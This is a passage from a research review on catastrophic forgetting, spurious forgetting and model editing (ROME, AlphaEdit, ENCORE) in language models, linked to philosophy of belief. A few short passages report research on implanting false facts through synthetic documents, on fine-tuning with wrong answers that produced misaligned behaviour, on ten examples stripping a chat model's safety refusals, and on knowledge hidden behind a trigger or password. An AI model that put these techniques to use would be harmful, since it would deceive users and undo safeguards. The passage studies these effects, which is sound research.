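With the new facts left out of the training set, accuracy on the other known facts was 96%, so the harm came from learning new facts and not from fine-tuning itself. Most of the facts were unrelated to one another, so this is another case of interference. Freezing the feed-forward layers prevented the interference only by preventing the model from learning the new facts.

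Penalties on changes to the weights, including elastic weight consolidation, left accuracy on the known facts between 78% and 84%. A penalty on changes to the model's outputs kept it at 91%, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to make the updates themselves more selective. They used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory layer replaced one of the feed-forward layers. The memory layer is a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. It works in three steps:

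1. Turn the current word's representation into a query and compare it with the keys.
2. Pick the 32 slots whose keys match best. (The layer does this four times in parallel, with different keys.)
3. Pass on a weighted average of the values in those slots.

Each word therefore uses only a tiny part of the table, but some slots help with almost everything, such as grammar, and changing those could do widespread damage. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each slot a score:

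score = (slot's share of all look-ups in the new material) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

Here B is the number of batches of ordinary text the researchers used for comparison, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. With 1,000 batches, the logarithm is about 0.001 for a slot that 999 of them used and about 4.6 for a slot that only nine used. If the new material uses both slots equally, the rarer one scores about 4,600 times higher. At each training step, the researchers updated only the 500 highest-scoring slots and froze the rest of the model.

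They then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, filling each batch with different wordings of a single fact. To measure forgetting, they asked it separate general questions and scored each answer by how much its words overlapped with the correct answer. The score fell 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but only 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well.

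The slots also give a rough idea of how widely a fact spreads. For each fact, Lin and colleagues typically found between 100 and 500 slots that the model used for every wording of the fact and for the question about it. The fact that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna had 169 such slots, but updating 25 slots at each step was enough for the model to learn it. The fact that Walter Hagen was the first American-born golfer to win the British Open had 193, and the model needed updates to 100 slots at each step to learn it.

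Changing the slots that little else depended on helped protect old knowledge. The table of slots was not enough by itself. Fine-tuning the whole model, memory layer included, caused much more forgetting, and choosing slots by how often the new material used them, without checking how often ordinary text did, caused somewhat more. Changing slots that little else depended on is close to the earlier calculation for Network A, where four weights that none of the old propositions used were enough to add "Fish have eggs".

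The comparison has some weaknesses, but the gap is too wide for them to explain, and it is good evidence that much of the usual damage is avoidable. The sparse method used a simpler training algorithm than the others, which used a version of Adam, although it also forgot less when all three used Adam. The scores are again averages, so an 11% drop doesn't show which old answers changed. Full fine-tuning on a stream of statements may also have changed how the model responds to questions, in which case 89% would overstate the loss of knowledge.

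Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, adapted the method for an existing model with half a billion weights. They replaced three of its feed-forward layers with memory layers. This damaged the model, so they repaired it with further training on general conversations. When they taught it trivia, sparse updates again caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. The best rule for choosing slots varied with the dataset, so there may be no single measure of which slots are safe to change.

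### Narrow training with broad effects

We should want a new belief to cause some wide changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts one at a time in a model with 70 billion weights. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, had another model turn the description into 40,000 varied documents, and fine-tuned the model on them.

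They then gave the model tasks that involved the fact only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. For most of the facts, the model's responses usually fitted the false fact better than the true one. A model that had learned a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

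These changes look like inference, which the requirement of independent change allows. Anyone who thought that ovens ran a hundred degrees hotter should also expect them to wear out sooner. But the models may not have worked out the consequences themselves, because the descriptions on which the documents were based included some implications of each fact. Documents of many kinds gave the fact a wider influence than simple rewordings of the description, much as varied examples made the fact about Zorvathine more usable.

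The same training could also cause interference by making the models too inclined to mention the implanted fact in response to unrelated questions. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues put a special tag at the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. A single fact can therefore affect answers where it is relevant as well as answers where it isn't, and a count of changed answers would not distinguish between them.

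Other broad effects follow no sensible pattern. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a 32-billion-weight model on fewer than a hundred examples each. The examples asked for the model's favourite sports team. The answer was always a team from the American South in the first set and a team from a coastal state in the second. Terry expected the first copy to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

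Instead, the two models changed in similar ways. Their answers showed more support than the original's for both the right to bear arms and abortion. The original almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, but both new models occasionally gave it 1. When the Southern model was asked to explain that rating, some of its answers defended it, some called marriage equality a basic human right, and some said the rating should have been 9.

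A regional pattern would have resembled a weak inference from someone's favourite team to where they live and how people there tend to vote. Terry's results look more like interference. Terry also points out that the training may have taught the models to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having, or may just have made them less coherent. Nine questions and one model of each kind are too few to separate these explanations.

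The distinction between inference and interference is harder to apply when training teaches a model to give answers that it otherwise treats as false. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that learned wrong answers of varying plausibility in four subjects. The less credible the answers were to the original model, the more misalignment (behaviour at odds with its developers' intentions) the trained model showed on tests outside those subjects. The trained model kept its general abilities, and the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options still distinguished true answers from false ones.

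That last result makes it hard to describe the change as a loss of old beliefs. The change was also not a sound inference, because the false answers were no evidence that bad behaviour is acceptable. The model may instead have generalised from a habit of giving answers it rated as false to a broader habit of behaving badly. Someone testing only the model's answers could easily mistake this for a change in its beliefs.

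## Is a forgotten fact erased or only out of reach?

A language model can fail a question about a fact it has learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that correctly answers where the band Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fails when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model still has the fact, since it answers the first question correctly.

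Interference experiments usually count a fact as lost when the model stops giving the right answer. The training may have erased the fact, or it may have only made it inaccessible, so that the model still stores the fact but no longer produces it. Two findings suggested that some knowledge survived. Early networks showed savings, meaning they relearned forgotten material faster than they had first learned it, and O'Neill and colleagues found raised log-probabilities for facts their models could no longer state.

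### Looking for a missing fact

Researchers look for a missing fact by changing the prompt, retraining the model briefly, reading its internal activity, or reversing part of the change to its weights. Each method can accidentally supply the answer, in which case recovering the fact is not evidence that the model had kept it.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using different prompts for the same fact. They counted a fact as "encoded" if a model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as "known" only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know.

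Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs only one success to count as encoded but four to count as known. The passage might also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues chose facts that were hard to guess from it. But when the models could choose from a list, they did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, so much of their trouble was in producing the answer.

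These models had not lost the facts through later training. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan studied that case in 2024 and found that a different prompt could restore abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. This definition of erasure is loose, because light retraining can bring back some knowledge that counts as erased.

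Retraining can instead make an erased fact look as if it was only out of reach, because training on a lost fact teaches it again. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), small networks easily relearned a deleted item from examples of that item, whichever method had removed it. As with savings, the speed of relearning has to be compared with the speed of learning new material. A better test is to retrain the network on some of the lost facts and ask about the others.

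Researchers often read a network's internal activity with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's hidden activity. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, used probes on image classifiers that had learned several tasks in turn. They called forgetting "shallow" if a probe could still sort the old images when the network's own output layer could not, and "deep" if the probe failed too. Replaying a small sample of old images prevented deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took a far larger sample.

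A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success shows that the network still responds differently to different kinds of image, but not that it still connects those responses with the right labels. Probes are also awkward for testing single facts. To find out whether Henry still has a trace of where his keys are, a researcher would have to train the probe on where other things are and hope that Henry's brain represents the location of his keys in the same way.

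### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In one of their examples, the safety-trained assistant model Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted every harmful request in their test. After fine-tuning on ten examples designed to make it absolutely obedient, it resisted none. Fine-tuning on another ten examples, in which it refused harmful requests, raised the share it resisted to about 99%. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, so ten could hardly have taught all of it again.

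They then ran a controlled experiment with invented biographies. A model learned statements about 100,000 people, then learned to answer questions about them, and finally learned about 20,000 new people. In the first 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the old facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at various points, retrained them on half of the old questions, and tested them on the other half. Copies taken during the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those taken at the end of the last stage scored 96%. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so those answers must have come from what the model had kept.

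Zheng and colleagues describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. This division is rough and doesn't explain what went wrong. The old and new tasks both involved questions about people's biographies, so it is strange that learning one would disrupt the ability to do the other. Elastic weight consolidation hardly helped. Freezing the model's lowest layers raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

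### A collapse that reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case where old facts return without retraining on old material. They taught a small language model six facts about each of 4,000 invented people, such as birthplace, university and employer. They divided the people into groups A and B. For each kind of fact, they assigned a random half of the possible answers to group A and the other half to group B, so nobody in group A shared a birthplace with anyone in group B. Once the model could recall all the facts, they trained it only on 500 new people.

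When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from group B's half, recall of group B barely suffered at first, but recall of group A went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** it dropped sharply, well before the model had learned the new facts.
- **Recovery:** it partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although group A never reappeared in training.
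- **Erosion:** it then declined slowly and did not come back.

At its lowest point, the model recalled only 12% of the 12,000 facts about group A. Recall in a version with feed-forward layers, which the main model lacked, fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%.

The recovery is unusually good evidence that the facts had survived, because nothing in the new training could have supplied them. The model's rankings also show that the facts had survived. At the lowest point, for 86% of the facts about group A, the correct answer still ranked above every other answer in that group's half, which contained at least 60 answers. Only answers from the other half ranked above it.

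### Why the old facts move together

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a network with two layers of weights. As in the two-weight network, each fact has a key:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

The vector μ is the same for every fact, eᵢ is random and specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, questions about different people's birthplaces share most of their wording, so their keys should share a component too.

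The first layer of weights turns the key into a hidden state, hᵢ. A normalisation step rescales it to a fixed length, and the second layer turns the result into a score for each possible answer.

As in the earlier overlap formula, training on a new fact moves the hidden state of an old fact in proportion to the overlap of their keys. The random parts of the keys are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is about α for every pair. The hidden state of any old fact a therefore changes at the rate

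dhₐ/dt ≈ −α δ̄

Here δ̄ is the error signal averaged over the new facts, where each fact's error signal measures how the error would change if its hidden state moved. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the old fact a, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction by about the same amount, which is the common shift.

The shift is large only if the error signals from the new facts point in the same direction. At first they do, because the model spreads its predictions about the new people over both halves while all the correct answers are in one, so every correction pushes toward that half. When the new answers come from both halves, the corrections largely cancel and there is no collapse.

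A common shift can hide a fact without erasing it. For example, suppose someone in group A was born in Boston, and the model gives Boston a score of 5, Denver (in the same half) 3, and Miami (in the other half) 2. If the shift adds 4 to every score in the other half, Miami rises to 6 and becomes the model's answer. But Boston is still 2 ahead of Denver, and subtracting the 4 makes Boston the top answer again.

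### How normalisation withdraws the shift

Normalisation makes the collapse worse at first. Suppose a hidden state has a shared part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a fact-specific part of length 4. The whole state has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves the specific part at 0.8. If the shift raises the shared part to 7.5, the whole length becomes 8.5 and rescaling leaves the specific part at only 0.47, even though the shift did not change it.

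This initially helps the model with the new people, because the specific parts of their hidden states point confidently to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the same shrinking gets in the way, and training starts to undo the shift. Palit and colleagues derive an equation for its size, s:

ds/dt ≈ α√d × σ(σγ_shared − sγ_specific) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of hidden units, and σ is the size of the specific part of a new fact's hidden state. The two γ terms measure how strongly, on average over the new facts, the shared direction and the specific parts favour the correct answers over the model's current predictions.

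Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the shift grows when σγ_shared is larger than sγ_specific and shrinks when it is smaller. At the start γ_shared is positive, because moving toward the right half helps. It soon falls to about zero, because moving along the shared direction doesn't help distinguish one new person from another. By then γ_specific is negative, which keeps the shift growing. When γ_specific turns positive, the shift shrinks. A fuller version of the equation matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range.

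The recovery is incomplete for two reasons. The force that removes the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift can remain. The second layer of weights also becomes biased toward the new answers, and normalisation does not reverse this bias.

Each old hidden state also drifts in its own way, because its key overlaps slightly more with some new keys than with others. Nothing reverses this fact-specific drift, and it causes the erosion. When the two-layer network got an old fact from group A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer of a randomly chosen new fact.

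Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by removing its parts. Without normalisation, the collapse was permanent, and with less overlap between keys, it became gradual forgetting. In the language model, they averaged the change in the answer scores over all the old facts of one kind, such as birthplaces, and subtracted that average from each fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. The subtracted numbers are the same for everyone in group A, so they can't contain any one person's birthplace.

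Replay countered the shift more than the drift. In the two-layer network, replaying 16 of the 128 facts in group A raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, because it countered a shift they all shared. It raised their recall at the end of training by less, from 54% to 62%.

### Testing a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues built the conditions for the collapse into their own models. To see whether it also happens in a model trained on ordinary text, they used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts on topics such as manufacturers, headquarters and citizenship. The model recalled 87% of these facts at the start. They then taught it one of two kinds of new fact, without replay. In both cases, no new answer began with the same token as any old answer.

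One set described invented people with randomly chosen employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The other paired real products with manufacturers that the model did not already associate with them. The invented people's names give no clue to the answers, but a product's name often does. For example, the name of a car suggests that its manufacturer is a carmaker.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%. For each newly recalled fact, the model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but below some continuation of the sentence that wasn't an answer. The new training made it more likely to give an answer, so this was a small gain in access to the facts.

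Recall of the old facts then fell in both runs. With the invented people, it dropped sharply, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined gradually. The drop was deeper and longer with a set of four times as many people. With the products, recall never recovered and kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that training didn't reverse the shift because the shared direction remained useful for choosing between manufacturers. This explanation is less certain than the one for the two-layer network, because the people and product sets differ in other ways too and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

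Palit and colleagues also tried to reverse the damage by removing part of the change to each of 112 weight matrices. Any such change can be split into simple components, each of which adds one pattern of output in response to one pattern of input. The team removed the largest component, called the top direction. For comparison, they removed a random component of the same size instead.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, top direction removed |
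|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the top direction of the weight change restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction had no effect. Recovered recall doesn't by itself prove that the old facts survived, because reversing the whole weight change would restore them even if training had erased them all. But the top direction made up only about 15% of a typical change, measured by squared size, so the edit is unlikely to have just put the old answers back.

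The edit also made the model lose many of its new facts, so Palit and colleagues checked whether it had only returned the model to an earlier stage of training. They compared the edited model with the ordinary one at the point where each recalled the same share of the new facts. When both recalled 34% of the new facts about products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%. The edit therefore did more than reverse some of the training, but the edited model still did not recall all of the old and new facts.

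### Which loss is the loss of a belief?

The common shift disables thousands of facts together but leaves the differences between them almost intact, so they can return together. Erosion acts on individual facts, and can damage the model's memory of one person's birthplace while sparing another's. If the collapse counts as a loss of beliefs, the small language model lost more than 10,000 of them while learning about 500 new people, and so badly failed the requirement of independent change. If only erosion counts, the failure is much milder, but it is still a failure because facts about the new people are no evidence about the old ones.

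The case for counting only erosion is that a belief can survive while its owner is unable to use it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend the view that believing something means having a stored representation of it, and they separate failures of storage from failures of access. They discuss Eric Schwitzgebel's example of someone who gradually loses the ability to recall and recognise a person's name. On their account, whether the belief remains depends on whether the name is still in memory, and different cues could help find out. Access also comes in degrees. The model at its lowest point fits this description well, since it failed open questions about group A but still ranked the right answer first among that group's answers. (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have language-like representations in mind, which the model may not have.)

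The recovery strengthens this case. It is much more natural to say that the model kept its beliefs about group A throughout the collapse than that it lost them and then acquired thousands of true beliefs about those people by studying other people.

In the ordinary sense of forgetting, too, a person can forget something and still believe it. In *Forgetting*, Frise (2018) argues that someone can forget a thing and know it at the same time. His example is a trivia player who knows that James Monroe was the fifth US president but can't come up with the name. The player may still be able to rule out James Madison.

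However, the model did not behave like this player. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue usually notices that something is missing and rejects wrong suggestions. During the collapse, the model gave wrong answers, mostly from the half that contained the new ones. This supports the other view, that the collapse was a loss of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dispositionalism as the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true, which includes agreeing with it and relying on it when making plans. A model that names Miami whenever someone asks about a person from Boston has few of those dispositions. Many who think of beliefs as stored representations would also hesitate to say that the model kept its beliefs, because they count a representation as a belief only if it is ready for use in reasoning and decisions.

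A dispositionalist could reply that an obstacle can block a disposition without destroying it. A paralysed woman who believes it is raining won't fetch her umbrella, but she would if she recovered. The comparison suits OLMo's run with invented people, where further training removed part of the obstacle. It is less convincing for the run with products, where the obstacle remained until a researcher removed it by editing the model using a copy of the original weights. It would be a stretch to say that the model still believed the facts it had lost in that run, even though the edit recovered most of them.

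Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, specify what information a person can use under which conditions, rather than saying simply that the person believes something or doesn't. In their example, Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't think of her name. Whether we say that he believes she lives there or that he doesn't, we wrongly predict one of these responses. In the same way, at the lowest point of the collapse, the network mostly couldn't use the facts about group A to answer open questions, but it could use them to choose among that group's answers.

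This makes the requirement stricter for Henry, because his other beliefs stay the same only if he can still use them in every way he could before. By that standard, the collapse changed thousands of unrelated beliefs even if it erased none.

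## Can one chosen fact be changed or removed in a trained model?

Model editing is a more deliberate way to change a fact than ordinary training. A researcher calculates one change to the weights that should make the model give a new answer about a chosen fact and disturb everything else as little as possible, much as a person who is told where their keys are updates that belief and few others. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

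### A layer as a memory

Each feed-forward layer of a language model has two weight matrices. The first turns the representation of a word into a long list of activations, and the second, W, turns that list into the layer's output. ROME treats W as a memory in which the list is a key, k, and the output is the value stored under it, v = Wk. When the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", the key at the end of the name retrieves a value with information about the Space Needle. Later layers carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Seattle".

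To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Find the key, k\*. Run the model on the name after many short, random openings, and average the keys.
2. Find the new value, v\*. Search for an output of the layer that would make the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k\* retrieves v\*.

The last step has an exact solution:

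new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. To find what the edit does to any other key, k, multiply the change in W by k:

change in the value for k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For the edited key the fraction is 1, so it gets the whole correction. Every other key gets a share that depends on its overlap with the edited one, much as in the earlier formula for training. Unlike that formula, this one includes C⁻¹, which discounts overlap in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. ROME therefore writes the new fact mainly into the parts of the key that little else depends on.

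### How well a single edit stays in place

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts that they compiled. Each comes with about ten questions on neighbouring facts, which are facts about similar subjects that share the edited fact's original answer. If an edit moved the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, these would be questions about other things in Seattle. A neighbouring fact counts as kept if the model still assigns "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris".

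| | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer more likely than old | 22.2% | 100.0% | 16.3% | 99.9% |
| The same, with the question reworded | 24.7% | 96.4% | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| Neighbouring facts kept | 78.1% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.9% |

The drop of 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL amounts to a net loss of about one neighbouring answer for every four edits. Fine-tuning a single layer on the new fact cut the figure in the last row to 40.4% in GPT-2 XL and 10.3% in GPT-J. In a second test, ZsRE, the other questions are about randomly chosen facts. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these correctly both before and after ROME's edits. Meng and colleagues warn that this test is not very sensitive, because damage is most likely among similar subjects.

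These averages hide the occasional edit that ruins a model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. In GPT-2 XL, single ROME edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and in extreme cases to over a million, at which point the model is useless. In Llama 3.2, a newer model, it rose only from 9.46 to 9.59. So a single calculated change usually leaves almost everything else alone, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

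### Making the overlap zero

ROME discounts the directions that other facts use, and null-space methods try to avoid them altogether. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looked for directions that none of those keys use. These directions make up the null space. A matrix P keeps the part of a key that lies in the null space and removes the rest. For a single edit, their solution has this effect on another key:

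change in the value for k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀPk) / (k\*ᵀPk\* + 1)

If k is a protected key, Pk is zero, so the value for k does not change. The 1 comes from a term that keeps the edit small. For a series of edits, a further term penalises changes to facts edited earlier.

The two-weight network from the discussion of overlap shows the difference. Fact 1 has the key (1, 0), fact 2 has the key (0.6, 0.8), and we want to change the answer to fact 2 from 0.6 to −1. Suppose that in ordinary inputs the first number in the key has 100 times the squared size of the second, and that fact 1 is the only protected fact.

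| Method | Weights afterwards | Answer to fact 1 | Answer to fact 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full training correction | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| ROME's formula | (0.985, −1.989) | 0.985 | −1 |
| Null-space formula, without the 1 | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

The null-space edit goes straight to the setting that fits both facts, which training reached only by alternating between them.

In a real model the guarantee is weaker. There are far more protected keys than numbers in each key, so the keys may well use every direction at least slightly, leaving no true null space. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if the keys' total use of it is below a small cut-off. The protection also covers only the sampled facts and others with similar keys. If a neighbour of the edited fact shares some of the "unused" directions, the edit will change it too.

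### After thousands of edits

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens as edits accumulate, using more than 500,000 questions and answers based on changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, ruined the models within the first few hundred edits. A method that stores its changes in separate copies of some weights avoided the collapse, but after 10,000 edits the model was no more accurate on the new facts than before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning with a small set of added weights did better over the whole series, especially when the researchers merged successive versions of those weights.

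*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) identifies two likely causes of the collapse. The first is overconfidence in edited facts. Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, gave an average probability of 0.49 to facts it had learned in the ordinary way, but between 0.75 and 0.99 to facts that researchers had edited in. The second is that the edited weights keep growing. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the edited matrices had grown to more than ten times their original size, and one edited layer's share of the total signal inside the model had risen from about 1% to almost 40%. With AlphaEdit, the matrices roughly doubled and the same layer's share rose to 7%.

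To limit the damage from repeated edits, the ENCORE method stops strengthening a new fact as soon as it is the model's most likely answer, and penalises growth in the weights. After 10,000 ENCORE edits, Llama 3 8B showed no noticeable loss on six general language tests.

Results were much worse on the neighbouring facts than on the general tests. In the table, the AlphaEdit results come from a replication by Suresh and Hariharan (2026), *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, and the MEMIT and ENCORE results come from Gupta and colleagues. All are for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, with 100 facts added at a time.

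| Method | Edits | New answer more likely than old | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| ENCORE | 10,000 | 88.8% | 60.1% |

Both measures compare two answers, so a model that had lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50% on each. MEMIT's results are at that level. ENCORE's 60.1% is much closer to 50% than to the unedited model's score, even though the edited model still does well on general tests. A model can evidently keep its language ability and school knowledge while editing disturbs thousands of its specific answers.

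The row for 5,000 edits is odd. Suresh and Hariharan found scores near 50% there in all four models they tested, yet GPT-J was back at 97.8% on its new facts by 10,000 edits. They leave open whether this recovery is real. A fault in the run or the scoring seems at least as likely, because GPT-J's results on general tests showed no matching collapse. The decline of Llama 3 8B is easier to believe, since its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit also failed outright on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, which have differently built layers. It worked very well on Qwen2.5-3B, where the share of neighbouring facts kept fell only from 84.0% to 80.0% after 2,000 edits.

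Some recent methods last longer. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) names two, UltraEdit and RLEdit, that hold up well over long series. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, started from the observation that adding 10,000 facts in one calculation does far less harm than adding them one by one. They derived a rule for single edits that leads to the same weights as the joint calculation:

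new W = W + λ(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

Here k and v are the new fact's key and value, and λ sets how much the new facts count. The matrix A has the same role as C in ROME's formula, but it includes the keys of all earlier edits as well as those of ordinary text, so each edit also avoids the directions that earlier ones used. The method calculates every target value from a saved copy of the original model, so later edits don't build on the distortions of earlier ones. In theory, the total change to the weights then stays within a fixed limit however many edits follow, whereas under the older rules the limit rises with the number of edits.

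In Qwen3-8B, this method succeeded on 98.8% of CounterFact edits after 1,000 single edits and 91.3% after 10,000, under a stricter rule that counts an edit only if the new answer is the model's first choice. The MMLU score fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. Accuracy on ZsRE's unrelated questions fell from 38.2% to 37.2%, and the share of CounterFact's neighbouring answers that were preserved fell from 11.3% to 8.8%. The ZsRE and neighbouring-answer scores are low partly because of the strict scoring, so the changes matter more than the levels. The damage is greater among similar subjects, as the overlap formula predicts.

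If the rule worked exactly, a model that gained 10,000 beliefs one at a time would end up identical to one that gained them together. In practice, the match is only approximate when the method edits several layers, because changing one layer alters the keys of the next. Networks A and B, which Ramsey and colleagues trained separately from random weights, were not related in this way.

### Is the old fact still there?

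ROME's formula appears to overwrite one value with another. Holmov and colleagues tested whether the old fact was gone. They looked for a single mask, a fixed set of weights in the edited layer to set to zero, that would restore the original answers for many facts. They trained the mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others.

The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights, depending on the model and method. On the unseen edits, it made the original answer more likely than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases. On a stricter test, the model's top answer matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases. The mask was the same for every fact and was not trained on these ones, so it is very unlikely to have supplied their answers. Most of the old facts must have survived the edit in some form.

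Holmov and colleagues think the edits work by overpowering the old facts. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's push toward the new answer was 35 times as strong as its normal push toward the original one. Later attention layers then responded mainly to this signal, while later feed-forward layers worked much as before. The mask removed the excessive attention. When they kept the mask in place while making new edits, ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38%, so the method seems to depend on this excess attention. The explanation fits well with the overconfidence and growing weights that Gupta and colleagues found. It may not hold for AlphaEdit or ENCORE, which Holmov and colleagues did not test with the mask.

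Whether an edit replaces the old fact or only overrides it may not matter much for changing one fact without changing others. Someone who learns that his keys are not in his jacket may still remember thinking they were, but he remembers it as a mistake. In the edited model, by contrast, the old answer is still active and is suppressed only because the new one is stronger, so a different wording or slight damage to the edited layer could bring it back.

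### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit using causal tracing. They added noise to the name "Space Needle" so that the model could no longer answer "Seattle", then restored one internal state at a time from a run without the noise. If restoring a state brought the answer back, that state presumably carried the information. Restoring feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the end of the subject's name, had the strongest effect. Edits also worked best there on average, which they took as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

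In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing where an individual fact is stored helps predict which layer to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and many seemed to be in layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. Yet editing in the usual layers changed these facts just as well. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

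Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods and when they scored edits on reworded questions or neighbouring facts. The result therefore doesn't seem to arise only because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little to predict. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered in others.

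A successful edit is good evidence that one answer can change while most others stay the same, but it doesn't tell us much about whether the model stored that fact separately, in the place the researchers changed. Hase and colleagues show that the same edit would probably have worked somewhere else in the model.

### Ripple effects

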